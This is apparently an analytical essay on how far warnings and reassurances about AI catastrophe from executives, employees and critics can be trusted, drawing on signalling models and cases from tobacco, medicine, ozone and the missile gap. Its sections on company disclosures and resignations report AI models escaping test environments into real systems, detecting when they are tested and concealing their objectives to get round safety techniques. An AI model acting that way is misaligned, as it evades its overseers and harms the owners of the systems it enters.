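| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | In 2023, that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up | Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI in 2025 |
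| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | In 2016, that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid | Wrote in 2025 that superintelligence, which Meta is trying to build, would raise new safety concerns |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | In 2018, that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped" | Became co-chief executive of an AI start-up in 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | In 2023, that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" | Said in January 2026 that "doomer" stories had done a lot of damage |

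Nvidia has the most direct interest in reassurance, since a slowdown would leave its chips unsold. Its shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars when its shares fell after Amodei's call to slow down. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021), Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI.

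These executives' statements are also some evidence against the theory that warnings of doom help sell AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic. If talk of extinction were the best advertisement for AI, their leaders would have good reason to repeat it, but they mostly say the opposite. One exception is Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Reassurance may also be in the commercial interest of a company that sells to cautious businesses, even if alarm helps a start-up that needs attention.

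Those who play down the risks of AI also have lobbyists. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, whose other backers include Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said he would need to know what the threat was before legislating. The lobbyists may have influenced him, but that was a reasonable thing to ask whether or not they did.

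LeCun's case is similar to Amodei's. He left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing an alternative to language models because he regards them as a dead end. The company gains if investors agree that language models are too limited to become very intelligent, and this is also one of his main reasons for thinking today's AI doesn't threaten humanity. He must also persuade people that his own, more capable machines will stay under control. But he was already arguing in 2019, years before he had a company, that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate unless people gave them one. He had worked for Facebook for six years by then, so this is weaker evidence that his views are independent of his interests than a 2013 conversation is for Amodei. His argument still needs an answer, and AI's record in mathematics since then has tested only the part about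 the limits of language models.

### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met a public relations adviser, John Hill. Scientists could refute a claim that smoking was safe, so the companies chose to say that nobody knew. The next month they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, denying that there was proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. Over the next decades they funded many studies of other possible causes of cancer and told journalists that a fair report needed both sides. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a small group of scientists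 who defended tobacco and also disputed the evidence on acid rain or global warming.

In a 1998 study, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether ties to the tobacco industry were associated with the conclusions of 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 articles whose authors had such ties, 29 concluded that the smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

Second-hand smoke is harmful, so authors with industry ties reassured readers about a real danger 94 percent of the time, and other authors did so 13 percent of the time. Suppose that both groups would always reassure readers about something harmless. A reassuring article by an author with ties would then be only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.07, times as likely if the smoke were harmless as if it were harmful. For an author without ties, the ratio would be 1 / 0.13, or about 7.7. A reader in 1998 should therefore have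 given almost no weight to reassurance from authors with ties and a good deal to reassurance from the others.

The comparison with AI has limits. Tobacco companies disputed statistics on thousands of smokers, while their own scientists privately accepted much of the evidence. Nobody has comparable data on extinction from AI, and no leaked memo shows that Huang privately expects it. A sceptic who calls the case unproven may just be describing the evidence accurately. But honest doubters can usually say what would change their minds, and they don't obstruct people who try to find out. The tobacco companies funded research for more than forty years and always said more was needed. An AI company that calls the danger speculative should therefore be willing to let outsiders test its models.

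Interested parties can also keep a harm from being noticed by leaving it unstudied. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten about AI's effects on users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction. They suspect that academics follow the industry's priorities because the industry has the money and computing power, and that companies see no profit in encouraging people to use their products less. They admit these explanations rest heavily on their own perception. If they are right, companies can divert attention from a present harm without mentioning extinction.

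### The same discount for everyone

In January 2026, Huang said that executives who ask governments for regulation are advocating for themselves, but the same is true of executives who ask governments to leave the industry alone. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, by Andreessen, and by Gebru's research institute. The first calls for global limits on AI, which experts would have to design. Andreessen's celebrates entrepreneurs and treats regulators as obstacles, and the text from Gebru's institute favours research led by the communities that AI affects. Three texts are a small sample, but in each one the writers' own kind of work becomes more important. People tend to notice this only in texts they disagree with.

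The formula for a warning from an interested party also works for reassurance. Suppose a safety advocate warns of a danger and a chip maker says there is none, each with separate evidence as good as in the earlier example. Again, *s* is the chance that a speaker would have said the same thing whatever the facts. The table shows how the two statements change the estimate of a listener who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real.

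| How the listener treats the two speakers | *s* for the advocate | *s* for the chip maker | Ratio for the warning | Ratio for the reassurance | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts only the advocate | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Discounts only the chip maker | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.67 | about 23% |
| Discounts both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Discounts the chip maker more | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.94 | about 14% |

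A listener who distrusts only one side can end up at 4 percent or 23 percent after hearing the same two people, depending on which side it is, while equal discounts cancel out. The last row is appropriate if the chip maker has more at stake, as Nvidia does compared with most nonprofits, but the discount should not rise in proportion to the money involved. A researcher who would lose a job may feel as much pressure as a billionaire who would lose a hundredth of a fortune. Hanna and Bender have sold a book arguing that AI is a con, and Yudkowsky and Soares have sold one arguing that it will kill everyone. Those stakes are small and similar, so a reader can ignore them and compare the books.

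Even in the last row, the two speakers raise the listener's estimate only from 10 to 14 percent. Any larger change has to come from arguments and evidence that listeners can check without trusting either speaker, such as Bostrom's reasoning about goals, LeCun's reply that machines need not want power, and the record of what OpenAI's agents did to other people's computers.

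## When does an interested party's word or conduct carry information?

A listener can learn from an interested party when their interests partly overlap, when the listener can check the evidence, or when the speaker has made a sacrifice that an insincere speaker wouldn't make. Economists have a model for each of these situations, and together the models cover most of what AI companies and their staff have said and done about catastrophic risk.

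### What an exaggerator can still convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Most estimates of the chance of extinction are cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such statements can convey when the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly false.

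Suppose the true risk is between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely beforehand, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants an accurate estimate, and the speaker wants that estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the listener took exact figures at face value, a speaker who knew the risk was 0.5 would say 0.6. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the speaker would say 0.7, and this would continue until exact figures carried no information.

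Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the speaker can say only "low" if the risk is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. A listener who hears "low" estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and a listener who hears "high" estimates 0.65. If the true risk is 0.2, the speaker would like an estimate of 0.3. Saying "low" leads to an estimate 0.15 below that, and saying "high" leads to one 0.35 above it, so the speaker tells the truth because the only available exaggeration is too large.

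The dividing line has to fall where the speaker is equally happy to use either word. If the line is at *d* and the bias is *b*, the speaker's preferred estimate there, *d* + *b*, must be halfway between the two estimates the listener might form, *d*/2 and (1 + *d*)/2. Solving for *d* gives 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. At a bias of 0.25, the line reaches zero, the "low" range disappears, and the speaker's words convey no information. In general, *n* different messages can be credible only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

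| How much too high the speaker wants the estimate | Most messages that can be credible | Ranges they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | Widths growing from about 0.02 to 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the message says nothing |

These are upper limits, because a listener who expects nonsense will ignore even a truthful "low". Nobody thinks that every level of AI risk is equally likely, so the figures do not carry over to real speakers, but two lessons do. A listener should hear Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, or Hubinger's more than 10 percent, as "high" rather than as a measurement. The ranges also get wider towards the top, so someone who wants the public alarmed is least precise when raising the alarm and most precise when offering reassurance.

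AI executives also address investors and legislators at the same time, which can make them more believable. Suppose an executive wants investors to overestimate the danger by 0.3, because danger suggests power, and legislators to underestimate it by 0.1. If the executive spoke only to investors, nothing he said would be credible. In public, both groups hear the same words. If he cares equally about each, his average bias is 0.1, which is small enough for him to say credibly whether the danger is low or high. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons described this effect in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). It is a reason to give more weight to warnings that legislators were bound to hear, and to notice when an executive tells legislators less than he tells other people, as Altman did in 2023.

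### Evidence that a company could publish

A company can show people a test result as well as describe it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that withholding such evidence can be as revealing as publishing it.

In a simple example, companies test their models for safety and get scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Each company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If the public assumed that silent companies had an average score of 50, every company above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the company with the worst score has no reason to publish, so the public can infer that a silent company has the worst score.

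In practice, a company's silence is harder to interpret, partly because the company may not have run the test. Ronald Dye added this possibility in 1985. If the public thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has a score, the company can safely hide anything below about 41, because it might have no score to publish. If the chance is 90 percent, it can hide only scores below about 24. A law that made every company run a certain test would therefore make silence stronger evidence of a low score, even if the law did not require anyone to publish.

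To learn anything from a company's silence, the public also has to know what the company wants it to think. If Anthropic wants to look safe, an unpublished test suggests a bad result. But if alarming results help sell AI, as some critics say, Anthropic would publish those and withhold the others, so an unpublished test would suggest that the model was harmless. A critic can't treat the same unpublished test as evidence of both. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems, and both paused some of their evaluations. The announcements don't prove that either company is candid, because the owners of those systems could have gone public themselves. But unlike estimates of extinction risk, they describe events that somebody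 else can confirm or deny.

Listeners learn nothing from silence that somebody has paid for. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity (company shares they had already earned) unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in Business Insider. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees* (2024). Before then, outsiders could not take the silence of OpenAI's former researchers as a sign that they had no complaints. It is a somewhat better sign now, although former staff still have to keep the company's secrets.

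### When only a believer would pay

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explains why employers might pay graduates more even if their education taught them nothing useful. In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 in effort and money, and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the able worker 0.75 and the less able worker 1.5, so only the able worker gets it, and employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability.

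The signal works because the reward is more than the act costs one kind of person and less than it costs the other kind. If a researcher resigns in protest, the money forgone is the same whether or not the protest is sincere. But a sincere researcher also gets something that a pretender does not, which is the relief of no longer helping to build something that might kill people. Let *c* be what the researcher gives up, *g* the fame, donations and job offers that follow, and *v* the value of a clear conscience. Only a believer will resign if:

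*g* < *c* < *g* + *v*

Suppose a whistleblower gives up $2 million by resigning and can expect $500,000 in benefits afterward. Someone who only pretends to believe the warning would lose $1.5 million. A believer would resign if a clear conscience were worth more than that. If the benefits were worth $3 million instead, anyone might resign, and the resignation would not be evidence of what the person believed. Judging whether a whistleblower is sincere therefore requires comparing what they gave up with what they stood to gain.

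Belief can also make the sacrifice smaller. Shares that pay off in 2035 are worth little to a person who expects humanity to be gone by 2030. This makes giving them up better evidence of belief, because a person without that belief would be sacrificing more. But it also means the dollar figure overstates how large the sacrifice felt to the believer.

Companies can send costly signals too. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government also labelled Anthropic a national security risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the company has told investors that the dispute could put customers off. This is good evidence that Anthropic is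 willing to lose business rather than allow some uses of AI. But a company could refuse to support surveillance and weapons under human orders without believing that AI might escape control.

### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement promise. TIME puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but thought it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He lost none of it, because OpenAI changed its policy the next month. That doesn't weaken the signal, which depends on what he expected to lose when he refused, and he had no way of knowing that OpenAI would give in.

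He has benefited since leaving. TIME included him in its 2024 list of influential people in AI, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. But he could hardly have expected this when he left. Around that time, he wrote that he was not sure the sacrifice had been worth it, did not yet know what he wanted to say, and was a bit scared of media attention. Members of an online forum suggested raising money to repay him, but only after he had decided. Someone who was only pretending to be worried would have had very little reason to expect to gain from the same sacrifice.

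The refusal shows most directly that Kokotajlo valued the freedom to criticize OpenAI more than what he expected to lose. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. This is stronger evidence about OpenAI than about the risk of extinction. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. His sacrifice doesn't support that particular number, because someone who put the chance at 20 percent could have made the same choice for the same reasons. For the estimate itself we still have only his word, though we have more reason to believe he is sincere than we do with most people.

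Jacob Coxon's case is weaker in some ways. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months, and its employees get no shares until they have worked there for six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Nobody has published the figure, but OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per worker (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), so a sum of that order is plausible at a rival bidding for the same people.

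The timing of Coxon's resignation is the most informative detail. He could have stayed two more months, collected shares and then resigned with almost the same speech, as someone after both money and attention would have done. He does still own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he stands to gain from his own warnings if such warnings make AI companies more valuable. But he accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", and the bill that Bernie Sanders promised in response would not help anyone's shares. Coxon also gained an audience that few 27-year-old researchers will ever have, as his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

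The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, dismisses Coxon, pointing to the four months and saying that such people speak up only after years of making a lot of money. Bode is right that the sacrifice is smaller than the headlines implied, since Coxon kept whatever he earned at OpenAI. But giving up future pay is still a sacrifice, even for someone who is already rich. Bode also says that Coxon expects software to gain full human-level awareness. In the posts that Fortune quotes, Coxon describes systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources, which does not require awareness.

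The better objection is that Coxon had little new to report. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He said models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, and he pointed to the many recent hacking incidents across the leading laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic had already announced theirs that summer. His resignation is strong evidence that he means what he says, but it adds much less to what an outsider could already have known about the models. Someone who resigned more quietly, but with documents, might persuade a careful listener more.

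A few alarmed resignations also don't show what the typical researcher thinks, because the companies are large. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees in February 2026, and in a workforce of that size a few people will feel strongly enough about almost anything to leave over it. The fact that most people stay doesn't show what the typical researcher thinks either, because the companies pay them well to do so.

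### Statements against interest

Courts have long applied similar reasoning to words. A statement made outside court usually can't serve as proof of what it asserts, because the other side can't question the speaker. American federal courts make an exception for statements against interest, on the rationale that people seldom invent things that hurt themselves. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may admit an absent speaker's statement if it was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs supporting evidence.

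The exception covers only remarks that harm the speaker, not whatever else the speaker says along with them. The Supreme Court held this in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), where a man whom police had caught with cocaine in his car admitted his part and said that the drugs belonged to someone else. This limit matters because a partial confession is a good way to make an accusation against someone else believable.

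It is useful to separate the parts of warnings about AI in the same way. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous and that China should therefore not have advanced chips, the part about chips hurts Anthropic's competitors and is no more credible for appearing next to an admission. Even the admission may not count as a statement against interest. It counts only if the speaker expected it to hurt their own interests, and saying "Our product could end civilization" might cost a company money or bring it in.

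Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon comes closer. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science work, its research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Claiming that a model might kill everyone could make it look powerful, but admitting that the company has no plan to prevent this only makes the company look unprepared, and Hubinger's own team is among those that would have to produce the plan. He probably risked little, because Anthropic presents itself as the candid laboratory and would look foolish if it fired him for candour. Since Anthropic tolerates criticism, its employees risk less by expressing alarm, which makes their alarm a little less informative than the same words from someone whose employer punishes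 dissent.

### A letter with 1,100 signatures

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The request appeared to go against their employers' interests, and some reporters and readers took it as a sacrifice.

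Employees risked little by signing. Suppose an employee holds $1.5 million in shares, the average year's stock pay at OpenAI, and a slowdown would cut their value by 10 percent. The slowdown would cost that employee $150,000, but one signature among 1,100 hardly affects whether it happens. If a signature raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the expected cost of signing is $15. Punishment was also unlikely, because no company would want to dismiss hundreds of scarce researchers for writing to the government.

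The signers may also have had something to gain. AI that can do AI research threatens the jobs of AI researchers before almost anyone else's, so an employee could want to slow it down to protect their own job. Nothing suggests that this is why people signed, but an outsider who discounts what executives say because they own shares should at least notice that employees may have an interest too.

So the letter is closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal, but it can still be informative. In Crawford and Sobel's model, cheap talk conveys more information the closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's, and employees who fear a disaster want to avoid it as much as anyone else. The letter also makes it hard to claim that only chief executives talk this way. But it doesn't show how common the worry is. Even if every signer had worked at OpenAI, they would have been little more than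 a quarter of its staff, and they came from several companies. Some who did not sign will have disagreed, and others will have been busy or cautious.

### Extinction in a share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, in which it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the whole filing at 335 pages. The warning seems to be a perfect statement against interest, since a company that wants the public's money is telling them that its product might end the world.

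American securities law explains much of it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an important false statement or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. The company can't defend itself by showing that the omission was an honest mistake. But investors have little claim against a company for warning of a danger that never arrived, because they have lost nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share sales, discourages long lists of generic risks and requires a summary if the list runs past 15 pages, but that is a much milder penalty than a lawsuit.

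Leaving a risk out of the prospectus could cost Anthropic far more than including it. If its share price fell by half after a disaster that the prospectus had not mentioned, the investors who bought its $81.3 billion of shares could claim about $40 billion. Suppose that adding a paragraph about the risk would put off a few buyers and cost the company $1 million. The paragraph is worth including if it lowers the chance of losing such a lawsuit by more than one in 40,000. A careful lawyer would include it whether or not anyone at Anthropic believed it, and a warning that would appear whether or not the risk was real has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

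The lawsuit argument has a gap, since extinction would leave no shareholders to sue. But lawyers had another reason to mention extinction, because Amodei had already given his estimate of 10 to 25 percent in public. Omitting this from the prospectus would have given investors reason to ask what else the company had told journalists but not them. The passage therefore follows from Anthropic's earlier warnings and isn't independent support for them.

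The wording is also cautious. In the full sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose existential risks if companies do not develop and run it with appropriate safeguards. An executive who considered those concerns silly could honestly sign that statement, because people have in fact raised them.

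Other passages deserve more attention than the famous one because they report things that have already happened. Anthropic says that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people have got around its safeguards. Nolan adds that the models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lawyer may add a hypothetical danger to be on the safe side but has little reason to invent an event. Courts have also treated it as misleading to describe a risk as merely possible after it has occurred, which pushes companies to report such events.

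The prospectus fits poorly with the theory that danger sells AI. Anthropic was asking investors for money directly, and its introduction described faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Extinction appeared among the risks. The law requires a section on risks, so the arrangement was not entirely Anthropic's choice, but the company could also have hinted at the danger in the introduction to advertise the power of its models. ABC News quotes it as expecting AI to transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did, which is a boast about AI's power that does not rely on danger.

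### Would a company that believed its warnings shut down?

The economist Dean Baker argues that a company which really believed its product might destroy humanity would shut down, so one that keeps operating must not believe it. The argument is appealing because a restaurant owner who thought there was a one in ten chance that the soup was poisonous would not keep serving it while calling for better food laws.

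The companies answer that others would keep building AI without them. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories would continue, perhaps with less caution, and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. Suppose Anthropic's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if they close. They think that staying open would lower it by 3 points, by making the industry more careful, and raise it by 1 point, by speeding up the race, which leaves it at 18 percent. They would then be acting consistently if they kept building AI, even though they thought there was nearly a one in five chance of catastrophe.

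If those two effects were reversed, the same leaders, with the same fear of AI, ought to close. Baker's test therefore measures what a company believes about its own influence at least as much as what it believes about the danger. Carrying on is still some evidence of insincerity, because a few sincere companies would stop and hardly any insincere ones would. If 70 percent of sincere companies and 99 percent of insincere ones would carry on, a listener who initially gave Anthropic a 50 percent chance of being sincere should lower that to about 41 percent. This is a small change for an argument that is usually presented as decisive.

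One problem with the appeal to competition is that every company can make it. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI to Google, and all of them to China, until each is racing because of the others. The same reasoning also leads people to start new competitors. OpenAI began partly as an answer to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start another laboratory. The conclusion is also suspiciously convenient, since it would have a company that fears catastrophe do exactly what a company that only wanted money would do. Coxon, who had worked at two of the competitors, told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead.

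Baker's conclusion still doesn't follow. If believers and pretenders behave alike, their behaviour can't show which of them is running a given company, so the reply from competition doesn't prove sincerity any more than Baker's argument proves the opposite. But competition stops being an excuse where a rule would bind every company at once. A believer who carries on only because of rivals should be eager for such a rule, help to write it strictly, and promise to stop if the others verifiably stop. A company's conduct towards legislation is therefore better evidence of its beliefs than its failure to close. Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed but better than its competitors', and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to excuse by pointing at rivals, because the bill would have bound them too.

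On 18 November 2026, a very different group drew attention to the same conduct in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Baker infers from the gap between Anthropic's words and actions that the words are false, whereas the signatories take the words seriously and conclude that the actions are reckless.

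Both readings fit the facts about Anthropic equally well, but they have different implications for AI itself. If Baker is right, Anthropic's warnings provide no evidence either way, and a listener must rely on other reasons for thinking AI dangerous or safe. If the charge of recklessness is right, the people who know the technology best are frightened of it and are building it anyway, which would be a much stronger reason for a legislature to step in.

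The signatures don't show which is correct. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced. Tegmark and Pinker can hardly have meant the same thing by "not safe". Some signers also had interests of their own. An accelerationist gains when the company that lobbies hardest for regulation looks hypocritical, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a nominal salary. As with the employees' letter in July, the signers gave up almost nothing by signing. But the statement's central charge, that Anthropic is racing to build the thing it warns about, doesn't depend on who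 signed, and Amodei has never denied that Anthropic is in the race.

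## How have interested warnings fared when they could be checked?

The best evidence of how much an interest distorts what people report comes from medicine, where researchers have tested similar products thousands of times with and without company money. Few AI warnings have been tested so far, and the results are mixed.

### What company money does to medical research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a review from Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by a drug or device maker were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers had too little data on harmful side effects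 to tell whether sponsorship made a difference to those findings.

The usual quality checks did not reveal the cause. Company studies assigned patients to treatments as fairly as other studies did, and more of them adequately concealed who had received which treatment. But a company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, and it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. In company studies, the conclusions also matched the results less often than in other studies.

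Part of the gap may not be due to bias, since companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Financial interest does not always push results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs, researchers without company money measured larger benefits than company-funded researchers. Even so, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 company-funded studies, compared with 21 of the other 28.

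The earlier formula for an interested speaker can turn the Cochrane figure into a rough discount. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, and that an independent trial favours a drug 80 percent of the time if it works and 20 percent of the time if it does not. Half of independent trials will then be favourable. If company trials are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, about 64 percent of them will be. The chance that a speaker would say the same thing whatever the facts, *s*, is then about 0.27. A favourable company trial would have a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 4 for an independent one, and would raise a prior of 10 percent to about 19 percent instead of 31. The tobacco-funded reviews of second-hand smoke deserved a much heavier discount, so the same figure can't be used for every industry.

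Readers do not reliably discount interested claims by the right amount. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American physicians summaries of imaginary trials of three imaginary drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named the funder as a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or nobody (Darrow, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, 2012). The physicians could tell rigorous trials from sloppy ones, but naming a company cut the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug by about a third, compared with naming nobody. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (*Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?*, 2012) that the physicians had marked down high-quality and low-quality trials similarly.

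Kesselheim and colleagues thought that rigour should matter more than funding. The surgeon David Gorski, writing for Science-Based Medicine, broadly agreed but pointed out that selective reporting can make even the best-designed trial misleading. The Cochrane review supports Gorski's caution, because standard quality checks did not detect the bias it measured. A rigorous company trial should therefore be discounted somewhat, though less than a sloppy one.

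Other doctors seem to make no allowance for a company's interest. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists. They rated the credibility of an imaginary trial at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a company had paid for it and 4.76 when it mentioned no company, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet when asked directly, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a company can influence a study's results. People can evidently know about an interest in general and still not allow for it in a particular case.

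### How DuPont came to support a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. It then spent more than a decade disputing the evidence and opposing new limits.

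British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont supported an international limit, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. But on 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

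James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in CFC regulation. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. DuPont was well placed to develop substitutes, but customers would pay more for them only if the law took CFCs off the market. Someone who accused the company in 1988 of backing a scare to sell new chemicals might have been partly right about its motives.

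But the case against CFCs did not depend on DuPont's word. Molina and Rowland had no substitutes to sell, and in 1987 scientists flew research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone levels were lower where levels of a reactive form of chlorine were higher. DuPont's interest had more influence on the remedy. Some of the substitutes that it and its competitors sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later restricted those too.

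### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a working one, and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The US Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers, and its contractors wanted the orders. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained by exaggerating, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

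The estimates tended to match the interests of the agencies that made them. In June 1961, Air Force intelligence thought the Soviet Union had about 120 launchers. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought it had only a few. By September, after studying photographs from new spy satellites, the agencies had cut their joint estimate to between 10 and 25. The real number was about four, and the United States was well ahead.

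This could happen without anyone lying. Analysts had no pictures of much of the Soviet Union, so they estimated what its factories could build and treated that as a guide to what they would build. The mistake lasted because of secrecy. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he would not reveal them, so voters could not judge for themselves.

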